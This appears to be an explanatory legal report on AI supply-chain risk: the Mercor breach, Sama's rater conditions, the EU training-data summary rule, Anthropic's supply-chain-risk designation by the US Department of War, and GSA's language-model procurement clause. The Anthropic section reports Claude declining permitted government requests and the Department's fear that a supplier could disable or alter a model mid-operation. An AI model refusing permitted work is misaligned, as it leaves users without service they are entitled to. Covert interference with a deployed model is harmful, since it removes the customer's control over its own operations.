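Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, was one of the vendors that gained from Scale's losses. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, spoke of a "huge influx of demand" from Scale's departing customers. Mercor had its own security failure in spring 2026. Hackers had planted code that steals passwords and access keys in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to the library. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code, but Mercor did not confirm this.

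Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor after a breach, according to Livemint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, which cites unnamed sources quoted by WIRED. OpenAI continued its Mercor projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training datasets, and said its users' data was safe, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Anthropic also investigated, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

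Whether Mercor broke its contracts depends on what it promised. If it promised reasonable security, it could point out that the attack affected thousands of companies. Its customers could reply that a careful company waits before installing new versions of outside software, and that others removed the malicious code within hours of its discovery. If Mercor promised unconditionally to keep the data secret, the care it took matters much less. Mercor probably has no claim against LiteLLM's makers, because open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties.

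Pausing work limits further exposure but does not recover stolen files. Before a breach, a developer can split a project among several vendors, remove product names from the instructions, and have raters work on its own systems so that the vendor stores no copies. A developer that brings the work in-house must secure the data itself. In June 2026 Meta paused its own programme for recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes as training data, after the programme left sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*).

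### The raters' working conditions

A developer may be responsible for raters' working conditions under its own supplier code, a customer's contract or local law. Raters who review violent or sexual material may need counselling and limits on their hours, and poor conditions can also make their work less accurate. The developer can offer a price high enough for decent wages, but it cannot tell from the data alone what the vendor pays the raters. If the vendor refuses inspections and confidential interviews with raters, the developer has to employ the raters itself or stop using the vendor.

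A customer can face claims over its vendor's working conditions, as litigation in Kenya over Sama shows. Sama moderated Facebook posts and later labelled data for Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, alleges irregular pay, poor mental health support and human trafficking. Nothias describes his lawsuit and two others against Meta in Kenya. The moderators' case against Meta and Sama began in 2022 and had not ended by April 2026, when Sama said it was losing a major Meta contract and would lay off 1,108 people, according to WHIO.

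Whatever Meta's reason for leaving, raters can lose their jobs when a large customer leaves, so a customer worried about conditions should first set a deadline for improvements. In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). If a vendor in liquidation has broken a warranty, the buyer may recover very little, even when the breach is clear.

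### Completing the EU summary when the vendor stays silent

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the mandatory form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

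A vendor's refusal to name its sources often does not prevent the developer from completing the form, because the required detail depends on how the developer got the data:

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Licensed from rightsholders or their representatives | Whether it has such licences, and the type of content, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets from third parties | The main datasets' names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
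| Scraped by the developer or on its behalf | The crawlers, collection dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Labelled by people the developer commissioned | A narrative description |

For an unnamed private dataset, the general description covers the type of content, its languages, and its nature, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted work. The developer can usually determine these by examining the files. The developer does not have to list the vendor's own sources. The Commission adopted this compromise to protect trade secrets.

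When a vendor scrapes web data to order, the developer must list the domains even though another company collected the data. Smaller developers must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A vendor might argue that it is selling an existing private dataset, which would need only the general description, and the developer needs to know how the vendor collected the data to judge whether that is true. The developer must also describe how it respected website owners' objections to text and data mining, including, where applicable, the opt-out methods its data suppliers followed, which it cannot learn by sampling the files.

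For models from before August 2025, a developer that cannot obtain some information despite its best efforts may state and justify the gap. The notice has no equivalent general allowance for newer models, although some parts of the form require only information that is practicable to obtain. A developer should therefore get the vendor's answers in writing before training, or use another source. The mandatory sections do not cover data that a model only looks up while answering, such as the drug database, unless the model is also trained on it.

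*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, almost seven months before enforcement began, and none came from a major developer. The hospital's software company would learn little about consent even from a complete summary, because a developer can report that a private dataset contains personal data without stating whether the people in it agreed.

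## Anthropic and the US Department of War: a supplier refuses the customer's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude to the US military but would not drop two limits on how the military could use it. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A court in California struck down one designation in August, and a court in Washington upheld the other in September. Companies that had built Claude into products for the military had to work out what they could still use.

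### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, often through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, though it did not have to spend close to that much. Anthropic supplied national security customers with dedicated models, called Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than its commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work with these limits in place, after vetting it for 18 months.

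In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

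Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

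Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Department, emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first against an American company.

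### Each side's reasons

Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully buy location records from a data broker, and a model could combine millions of them into a detailed account of one person's life. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It said it accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

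WFMD reports that the Department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the uses Anthropic feared, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the Department uses Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told Anthropic that a supplier could not have a veto over the Department, and that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

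Michael set out the security case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations, referring to a December offer under which the Department could call Anthropic for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. He also objected to Anthropic's statements in the press and to an Anthropic executive questioning the use of Claude in a military operation.

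He gave a simpler reason on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so the companies that build weapons could not rely on Claude. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits left at the end of the negotiations. But a weapons maker might reasonably worry about how Anthropic would interpret "lethal autonomous warfare" in a particular project.

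Thayer (2026) makes the government's case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur, since it had stated its limits openly.

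The limits also did not work the way the memo describes. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. If the Department had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic could have claimed a breach of contract, but the model would have kept running. The remaining risk was that Claude's training might lead it to refuse a task, and accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed that risk.

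### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. In the terms it published, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract bars using the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

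Anthropic wanted limits that would stay the same even if the law or the Department's policy changed. OpenAI's contractual limit on weapons depends partly on Department policy, which the Department can rewrite. OpenAI relies more on technical control, running the models in the cloud, keeping its own safety filters and involving staff with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and noted that even OpenAI had later called its announcement confusing.

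OpenAI's arrangement gives it more practical power to interrupt the military than Anthropic had. OpenAI hosts its model and filters requests, so it can stop an answer, while Anthropic had handed over a fixed copy. If the Department was worried that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's contract did not obviously reduce that risk. The Department may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared most about having the words "all lawful purposes" in the contract.

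### Refusing new terms is not a breach

Anthropic did not break a promise by refusing the Department's terms. Mayer Brown writes that the Department asked Anthropic to waive restrictions in the July 2025 contract. The existing terms remained in force until both sides agreed to new ones or one of them ended the agreement. GenAI.mil was a new deployment, and a company may decline to sign a new contract for almost any reason.

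Anthropic did not repudiate the contract either, because it offered to continue on the existing terms, and later to supply its models at nominal cost during the move to another company. The Department would have had a claim if Anthropic had tried to stop the military from using Claude for a permitted purpose. Asking about a use does not amount to stopping it, and Amodei had confirmed before the designations that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

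The Department was also free to leave. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate for convenience, and Anthropic had no right to the unspent part of the $200 million. It is unclear whether the Department ever terminated on that basis. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in the California case that none had yet ended.

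An ordinary customer could have stopped buying Claude, but the Department needed a statute to stop other companies from using it.

### Two statutes and two definitions of risk

The Department used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010 and concerns defence purchases for national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both laws define supply chain risk in similar terms, but the differences decided the cases.

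| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the designation covers | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology more broadly, including products that contain it |
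| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and decided to make the injunction permanent. She held that Congress aimed section 3252 at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the Department had not followed the statute's procedure. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with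 Anthropic.

The government's evidence weakened during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future model. The California court noted that the Department tests each new model before using it and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

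Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She cited Michael's "very close" email as a sign that the security reasons were a pretext. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin's ruling did not require the Department to keep using Claude, and left it free to end its contracts lawfully.

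### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

In April, with the United States at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in wartime purchasing.

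Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" in FASCSA as covering a supplier that shapes a product in ways that could stop it from doing what the government needs, even without hostile intent. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once declined requests from government users. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges' conclusion that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk. The judges did not need to decide whether Anthropic could access a model after it was installed.

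The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic campaigned on AI safety. The Department had not given the advance notice that FASCSA requires, but the majority treated this as a harmless error, according to Mondaq. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on wartime urgency and on Anthropic's chance to respond later.

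Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in her view, FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as section 3252. Anthropic had similarly argued that "manipulate" should mean something as hostile as the acts listed before it in the definition, which are sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. The majority could answer that the list also includes extracting data, which a supplier might do for commercial reasons, and that Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "adversary".

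The majority's reading of the words is defensible, but its use of the facts is less convincing. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Claude Gov exists partly to avoid them, and the Department could have tested it for refusals.

The reading also has few obvious limits. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI's filters. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply chain risk. The majority answered that the President and the Secretary of War must balance such risks. That leaves a supplier with little protection if they balance them badly.

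### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also pointed to the conflict with the California decision and to the missing notice. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports.

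Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects one here because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the dissent and the size of the power at stake are better reasons to expect a rehearing. The court may still prefer not to intervene while it considers the country to be at war. The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November.

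### What contractors had to check, certify and remove

The Department's chief information officer issued a memo ordering Anthropic's products off the Department's systems within 180 days. The California court dates the memo to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March. The memo extended the ban to defence contractors and told officials to write the ban into current and future contracts. The 180 days ended at the start of September, but Mondaq gives 30 September as the Department's deadline for ending all activity involving Anthropic.

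FASCSA applies to contractors and all their subcontractors through a standard flow-down clause. The clause relies on the System for Award Management (SAM), a government website where agencies post exclusion orders.

| Duty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Check SAM for new exclusion orders | At least every three months |
| Report an excluded product supplied to the government or used in the contract | Three business days |
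| Report how the contractor will fix the problem | Ten business days |
| State in a bid whether it will use excluded products, after a reasonable inquiry | With the bid |

In March Mayer Brown advised contractors that they might have to investigate and report their use of Claude even before anyone modified their contracts. Mondaq takes the narrower view that contractors have no duty to remove Claude or certify its absence until a contracting officer, the official with authority to bind the government, directs them to in writing. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement anyway. The narrower view seems legally right, because the clause depends on a published order, and Steptoe found in October that the Department had still not posted one on SAM. The cautious advice may still make commercial sense for a company that wants another defence contract.

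The Department also asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. A broad certificate is dangerous because a contractor may not know that a programmer uses Claude to draft test code, or that a subcontractor's customer service tool runs on it. A company that knowingly or recklessly certifies something false risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. Contractors should therefore limit the certificate to work under the contract and keep a record of what they checked.

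The FASCSA ban covers only products the contractor provides or uses "as part of the performance of the contract". An aircraft company could keep Claude in its commercial division if it can show that nobody uses it on the Air Force contract. Steptoe notes that the Department has suggested a wider ban on certain systems, which may exceed its powers.

Some companies dropped Claude even though the designations did not require it. According to the California court, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. That agency is outside the Department of War, so the designations did not cover the work, although Trump's order to all agencies gave the partner reason to worry. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them.

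Replacement is harder inside a military system. Palantir helped bring Claude to classified networks in 2024. Before it could connect another model to the software that analysts use during operations, the Department and the cloud provider would have to test that model. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Michael said that by 20 November it was not using them for "war activities".

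The "any lawful use" term creates another problem for contractors. Suppose a contractor grants the Department that right over a product built on Claude, while its own contract with Anthropic still forbids two uses. If the Department asks for either use, the contractor must break one of the contracts. Like the molasses dealer Dunbar, it would have little hope of being excused, because it knew the terms of both contracts. Before signing, it should get Anthropic's consent or choose another model.

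### Can a contractor charge the government for the change?

Suppose the hospital's software company had built its summary tool on Claude and sold it to a military hospital, and a contracting officer then ordered the company to remove Claude. Based on the figures used earlier, replacing the model and retesting the product would cost $1.1 million.

The contractor may recover some or all of this cost. Many federal contracts let the contracting officer order certain changes to the work. In return, they require an equitable adjustment, which is an increase in price or time to reflect the change. The contractor usually has thirty days to claim it, and Mayer Brown therefore advises contractors to document the effect on cost and schedule. The claim is strongest if the contract specified Claude, because the government has then changed what it ordered. If the contract asked only for accurate summaries,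 the government may argue that the choice of model was always the contractor's risk.

The government may also argue that the contractor agreed to obey exclusion orders when it accepted the FASCSA clause, so obeying one is not a change. The contractor can reply that the Department never posted the order on SAM, and that under the clause new orders should reach existing contracts through a modification, which is when the parties would normally adjust the price. That reply is fairly strong while the order remains unposted.

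The standard terms for commercial software contracts, by contrast, allow changes only by written agreement of both sides. The software company can ask for the $1.1 million before agreeing to remove Claude. The government can then terminate for convenience and pay for the work done and reasonable termination costs, which may be much less. So the company has some bargaining power, but not enough to insist on the full amount.

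The government could also rely on *Horowitz v United States* (1925), in which a buyer of government silk lost money when the government stopped rail shipments of silk. The Supreme Court held that the government, as a party to a contract, is not liable for its public and general acts as a sovereign. This defence looks weak here because the exclusion of Anthropic is not very general, since it applies to one supplier and to the Department's own purchases.

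Extra time is easier to obtain than extra money. Standard federal clauses excuse delays caused by acts of the government, so the ten weeks of testing should not put the software company in default. A subcontractor has no contract with the government and must claim through the main contractor, which has less reason to press another company's claim. In every case the company should ask the contracting officer for a written order, because another official's phone call may not bind the government to pay.

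### What the contractor still owes Anthropic

An order to remove Claude from military work does not by itself release a contractor from its contract with Anthropic. The contractor can still lawfully pay Anthropic and use Claude for other customers. The June export order, by contrast, barred Anthropic from supplying foreign nationals at all.

The contractor's best argument is frustration of purpose, which excuses a buyer when an unforeseen event destroys the main reason for the contract. The contractor has to show that both sides understood that reason. A purchase of Claude Gov for one named defence programme might qualify, but a general subscription would not.

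In California, whose law usually applies, the best-known case is discouraging for a contractor. In *Lloyd v Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased premises mainly to sell new cars, and the government then restricted new car sales during the war. The landlord offered to let him use the premises for other purposes. The California Supreme Court held him to the lease because the restrictions had been foreseeable and the premises still had value. A contractor could distinguish the case because the government had never designated an American company before March 2026, but that argument will not help with contracts signed since then.

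Many customers will not need an excuse to stop buying, because the standard terms let them leave at any time. The software company with the military hospital can therefore close its account and stop paying. The problem arises when a customer has negotiated a minimum spend. If the company has promised to buy another $1.0 million of Claude and can use only $0.3 million for its commercial customers, it will probably owe Anthropic the remaining $0.7 million. It could include that amount in its claim against the government, which will ask why the company made such a commitment.

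The contractor is unlikely to have a claim against Anthropic for provoking the designation. Anthropic had promised its customers a model, and its standard terms did not oblige it to accept the Department's terms or remain eligible for government work. A company that sells mainly to the military can ask for a clause that lets it end the contract without charge and recover prepaid fees if the government excludes the developer. The developer will probably agree more readily if the clause covers only the spending that the exclusion affects.

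## The US government's purchasing clause for language models: three drafts of who is responsible

Civilian agencies also buy AI products built on models from companies they have no contract with. Many of these agencies order through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. GSA published a draft of clause 552.239-7001 for these contracts on 6 March 2026, a revised draft on 17 June and the final text on 28 September.

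The final text took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulation immediately and consult on a permanent rule later. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to new GSA solicitations, and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

All three versions require reports of security incidents and of changes that make a model less safe or accurate. A contractor that builds on another company's model often learns of these only if the developer tells it. Suppose a veterans' hospital orders the software company's summary tool through GSA. On 1 May an intruder copies patients' notes from the model developer's servers, and the developer finds out that day. The same week the developer updates the model, and the summaries begin to leave out drug allergies. The developer reports neither event.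 On 10 May the software company reads about the intrusion in the news and contacts the developer, which refuses to discuss the intrusion or the update.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data, unless the model is incidental or part of a common commercial product | The agency is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it |
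| Suppliers covered | Any "Service Provider", even if it is not a subcontractor | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Contractor's duty | Responsible for the supplier's compliance | Due diligence, with flow-down clauses or written attestations | "Best efforts" at due diligence, with flow-down clauses |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
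| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | No cap | Only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

### March: responsible for every service provider

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made the contractor "responsible for the Service Provider’s adherence to this clause". A service provider was any company outside the contract that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". If the software company used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it would have been responsible for both Anthropic's and Amazon's adherence.

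The contractor or the service provider had to report to the contracting officer and the government's cybersecurity agency "within 72 hours of the discovery of any confirmed or suspected incident". The draft did not specify whose discovery started the 72 hours. Since either company could owe the report, the period arguably began with the developer's discovery on 1 May. The software company would then have been in breach from 4 May, six days before it knew about the intrusion.

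The rule on model changes was less strict. Once the contractor identified a change that materially weakened safety guardrails or the truthfulness of outputs, it had seven days to report it. For the software company, those seven days would have started only when it noticed the missing allergies. The contractor also had to use "reasonable effort" to give the government a trial period with any successor model, thirty days for a major version and fifteen for a minor one. A written request to the developer might have met that standard even if the developer rejected it.

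The developer would not have breached any duty to the hospital, because the two had no contract. It would have breached a duty to the software company only if its contract with that company required it to report. The draft clause was worded to prevail over a service provider's commercial terms, but a contract between the government and the software company cannot change the software company's contract with the developer.

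The hospital could have suspended the tool. Under the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, it could also have terminated for cause if the software company failed to comply with the contract. Those terms excuse a failure that was beyond the contractor's reasonable control and not its fault. Like the molasses dealer, the software company would have had a weak excuse if it had never asked the developer for the promise it needed. If it had asked and the developer had refused, the hospital could argue that the company should have chosen another developer or disclosed the problem before signing.

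The hospital also ran less risk than a private customer if it misjudged the breach. If the government wrongly terminates a contract for cause, the standard terms treat the termination as one for convenience, so the contractor cannot recover its lost profit.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, objected to the draft's ban on AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. It pointed out that even American companies use global cloud infrastructure, foreign training data and open-source components from around the world. In June, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of American-controlled models.

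### June: four roles and a chance to fix the problem

The June draft divided suppliers into four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes them as the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own flow-down clause, and a company received one for every role it held, so a developer that hosted its own model would have received two.

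The contractor had to exercise due diligence in choosing and overseeing these companies. It could show compliance by passing the requirements down to its suppliers or by obtaining attestations that they had implemented them (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). It also had to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of any known failure by a supplier to follow the clause.

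This was fairer to the software company. If the developer had accepted the flow-down clause, its silence breached its contract with the software company. The software company learned of the refusal on 10 May and had until 13 May to report it. If it met that deadline, it had a good argument that it had kept its own duty. If the developer had accepted no clause and signed no attestation, the software company would have been in difficulty from the start, with no agreed way to show compliance.

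The June draft still left the software company at risk of breach when a developer updated its model. It required thirty days' notice before any planned material change, including a change to the model. Developers plan their updates, but the software company had no part in that planning and could not announce them. A strict contracting officer could have called the missing notice a breach, and the company would have argued that it could give notice only of plans it knew about.

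The draft also introduced a form of notice and cure, but only for decommissioning costs. The contractor would owe these only if the government had sent specific written notice that the product breached the "Unbiased AI Principles" and had then terminated for cause because the contractor failed to fix the problem. The principles required truthful answers as well as political neutrality, so an inaccurate summary might breach them, but failing to report an intrusion would not.

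A cure period doesn't help much if it is shorter than the time needed for the repair. Federal cure notices customarily allow at least ten days, while the software company needs ten weeks to test a replacement model. It could meet a ten-day deadline by returning to the previous version, if the developer still offered it, or by switching the tool off. Switching it off would protect patients but leave the company unable to perform the rest of its contract. The company should ask for a cure period that runs until it has finished testing, provided that the tool stays offline.

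The June draft was stricter on truthfulness than the March draft, which required the contractor to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the system followed the principles. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that GSA had dropped the qualifier, so a contractor could no longer use its provider's commercial practices as an excuse.

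### What industry asked for before the final text

Most of the summer's criticism concerned duties that contractors could not perform or pass on. The Coalition argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor should be responsible only for matters within its control. BSA, which represents software companies, objected that a contractor cannot impose requirements on a model developer above it in the supply chain. Pullin and colleagues added that some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

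The clearest example was developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the software company and never see a patient's note. The PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties for these developers unworkable, although it welcomed other changes in the draft. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, wanted to exclude open-weight developers that did not host the model. It also asked GSA to require only reasonable and practicable steps to pass duties on to suppliers, and to preserve standard commercial terms.

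Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA largely adopted this principle, and the final clause requires contractors to pass its obligations on only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI.

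GSA did not accept the request to preserve commercial terms. The clause still overrides contractors' commercial agreements when they conflict with it, although GSA clarified that the clause supplements the standard federal terms for commercial purchases (Mondaq, 2026). That probably explains the mixed reaction in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, which reports relief among earlier critics but also worries about how the clause will work in practice.

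### The final text: best efforts and actual knowledge

The final clause defines a subcontractor as any supplier to the contractor, or to another subcontractor, that handles government data in connection with the contract. A developer that sells on standard terms is therefore a subcontractor, rather than an independent third party, if it hosts the model and receives patients' notes, whatever its terms call it. The definition binds the software company, but the developer is bound only if it agrees to the flow-down.

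The final clause requires the software company to use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence when it selects and oversees the developer. FedScoop presents this as more demanding than the June draft, which required the company to exercise due diligence. It could also be less demanding, because the company now has to try to do so. American courts have not consistently distinguished best efforts from reasonable efforts, so the company should keep a record of what it asked for, what the developer answered and which other developers it considered.

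MeriTalk reports that the software company has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer after it gains "actual knowledge" of a material violation of the clause. The developer's refusal on 10 May is probably a violation if the developer had accepted the reporting duty. The software company would then have until 13 May to report it.

The clause also requires a report of any security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates until the incident is over. The news report on 10 May might count as discovery, so the software company should report what it knows by 13 May, even if it can say only that the developer will not answer. The daily updates would add little, but they would show the hospital that the developer is holding up the response.

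The contractor must report within seven days any material model change that materially weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less accurate. The developer may not disclose such a change, but the software company can look for it by running the same 200 test notes through the tool every night. If the number of missed allergies jumps from one to nine, it should report the change. A company that never tests may learn much later, and a rule that applies only once the company knows of a change could reward it for not looking. The duty to use best efforts to oversee subcontractors reduces that incentive, since a company can hardly claim best efforts if it never checks the model.

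If the software company obtained the flow-down, tested the tool and reported on time, the developer is probably the only company that broke its promises. But the software company "remains responsible for implementing the clause", in FedScoop's words, and the hospital can act without proving a breach. According to the text FedScoop quotes, "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." The clause no longer ties this right to unresolved performance issues.

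The right to suspend use is more useful to the hospital than termination, because it can stop using the summaries on the day doctors notice a missing allergy and investigate afterwards. But the software company risks losing revenue even if it has done nothing wrong. If the hospital pays for each summary, revenue stops at once. If it has bought an annual subscription, the parties may argue about whether the fee continues. The order should settle that in advance, perhaps with no fee during a suspension that the product caused and the full fee during any other.

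The clause may not apply if a hospital buys a patient-records system that includes a small summary feature. The final text excludes language models that are incidental or ancillary to a commercial product, and models that a contractor uses only for its own internal work. Patients need the same accuracy whether or not the clause applies, so a hospital that relies on the summaries should write the reporting duties into its order.

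### Who pays for removing the product

Decommissioning means taking the tool out of service, which may include moving records to another system and retraining staff. Suppose the hospital's order is worth $2.0 million and the reasonable cost of removing the tool is $0.7 million.

Under the March draft, the software company would have owed the whole $0.7 million if the hospital had terminated because the company broke the Unbiased AI Principles. The company could have argued that it made commercial efforts to keep the summaries truthful. If the hospital had terminated only because of the unreported intrusion, this provision would not have applied, but the hospital could still have sought damages under the ordinary rules.

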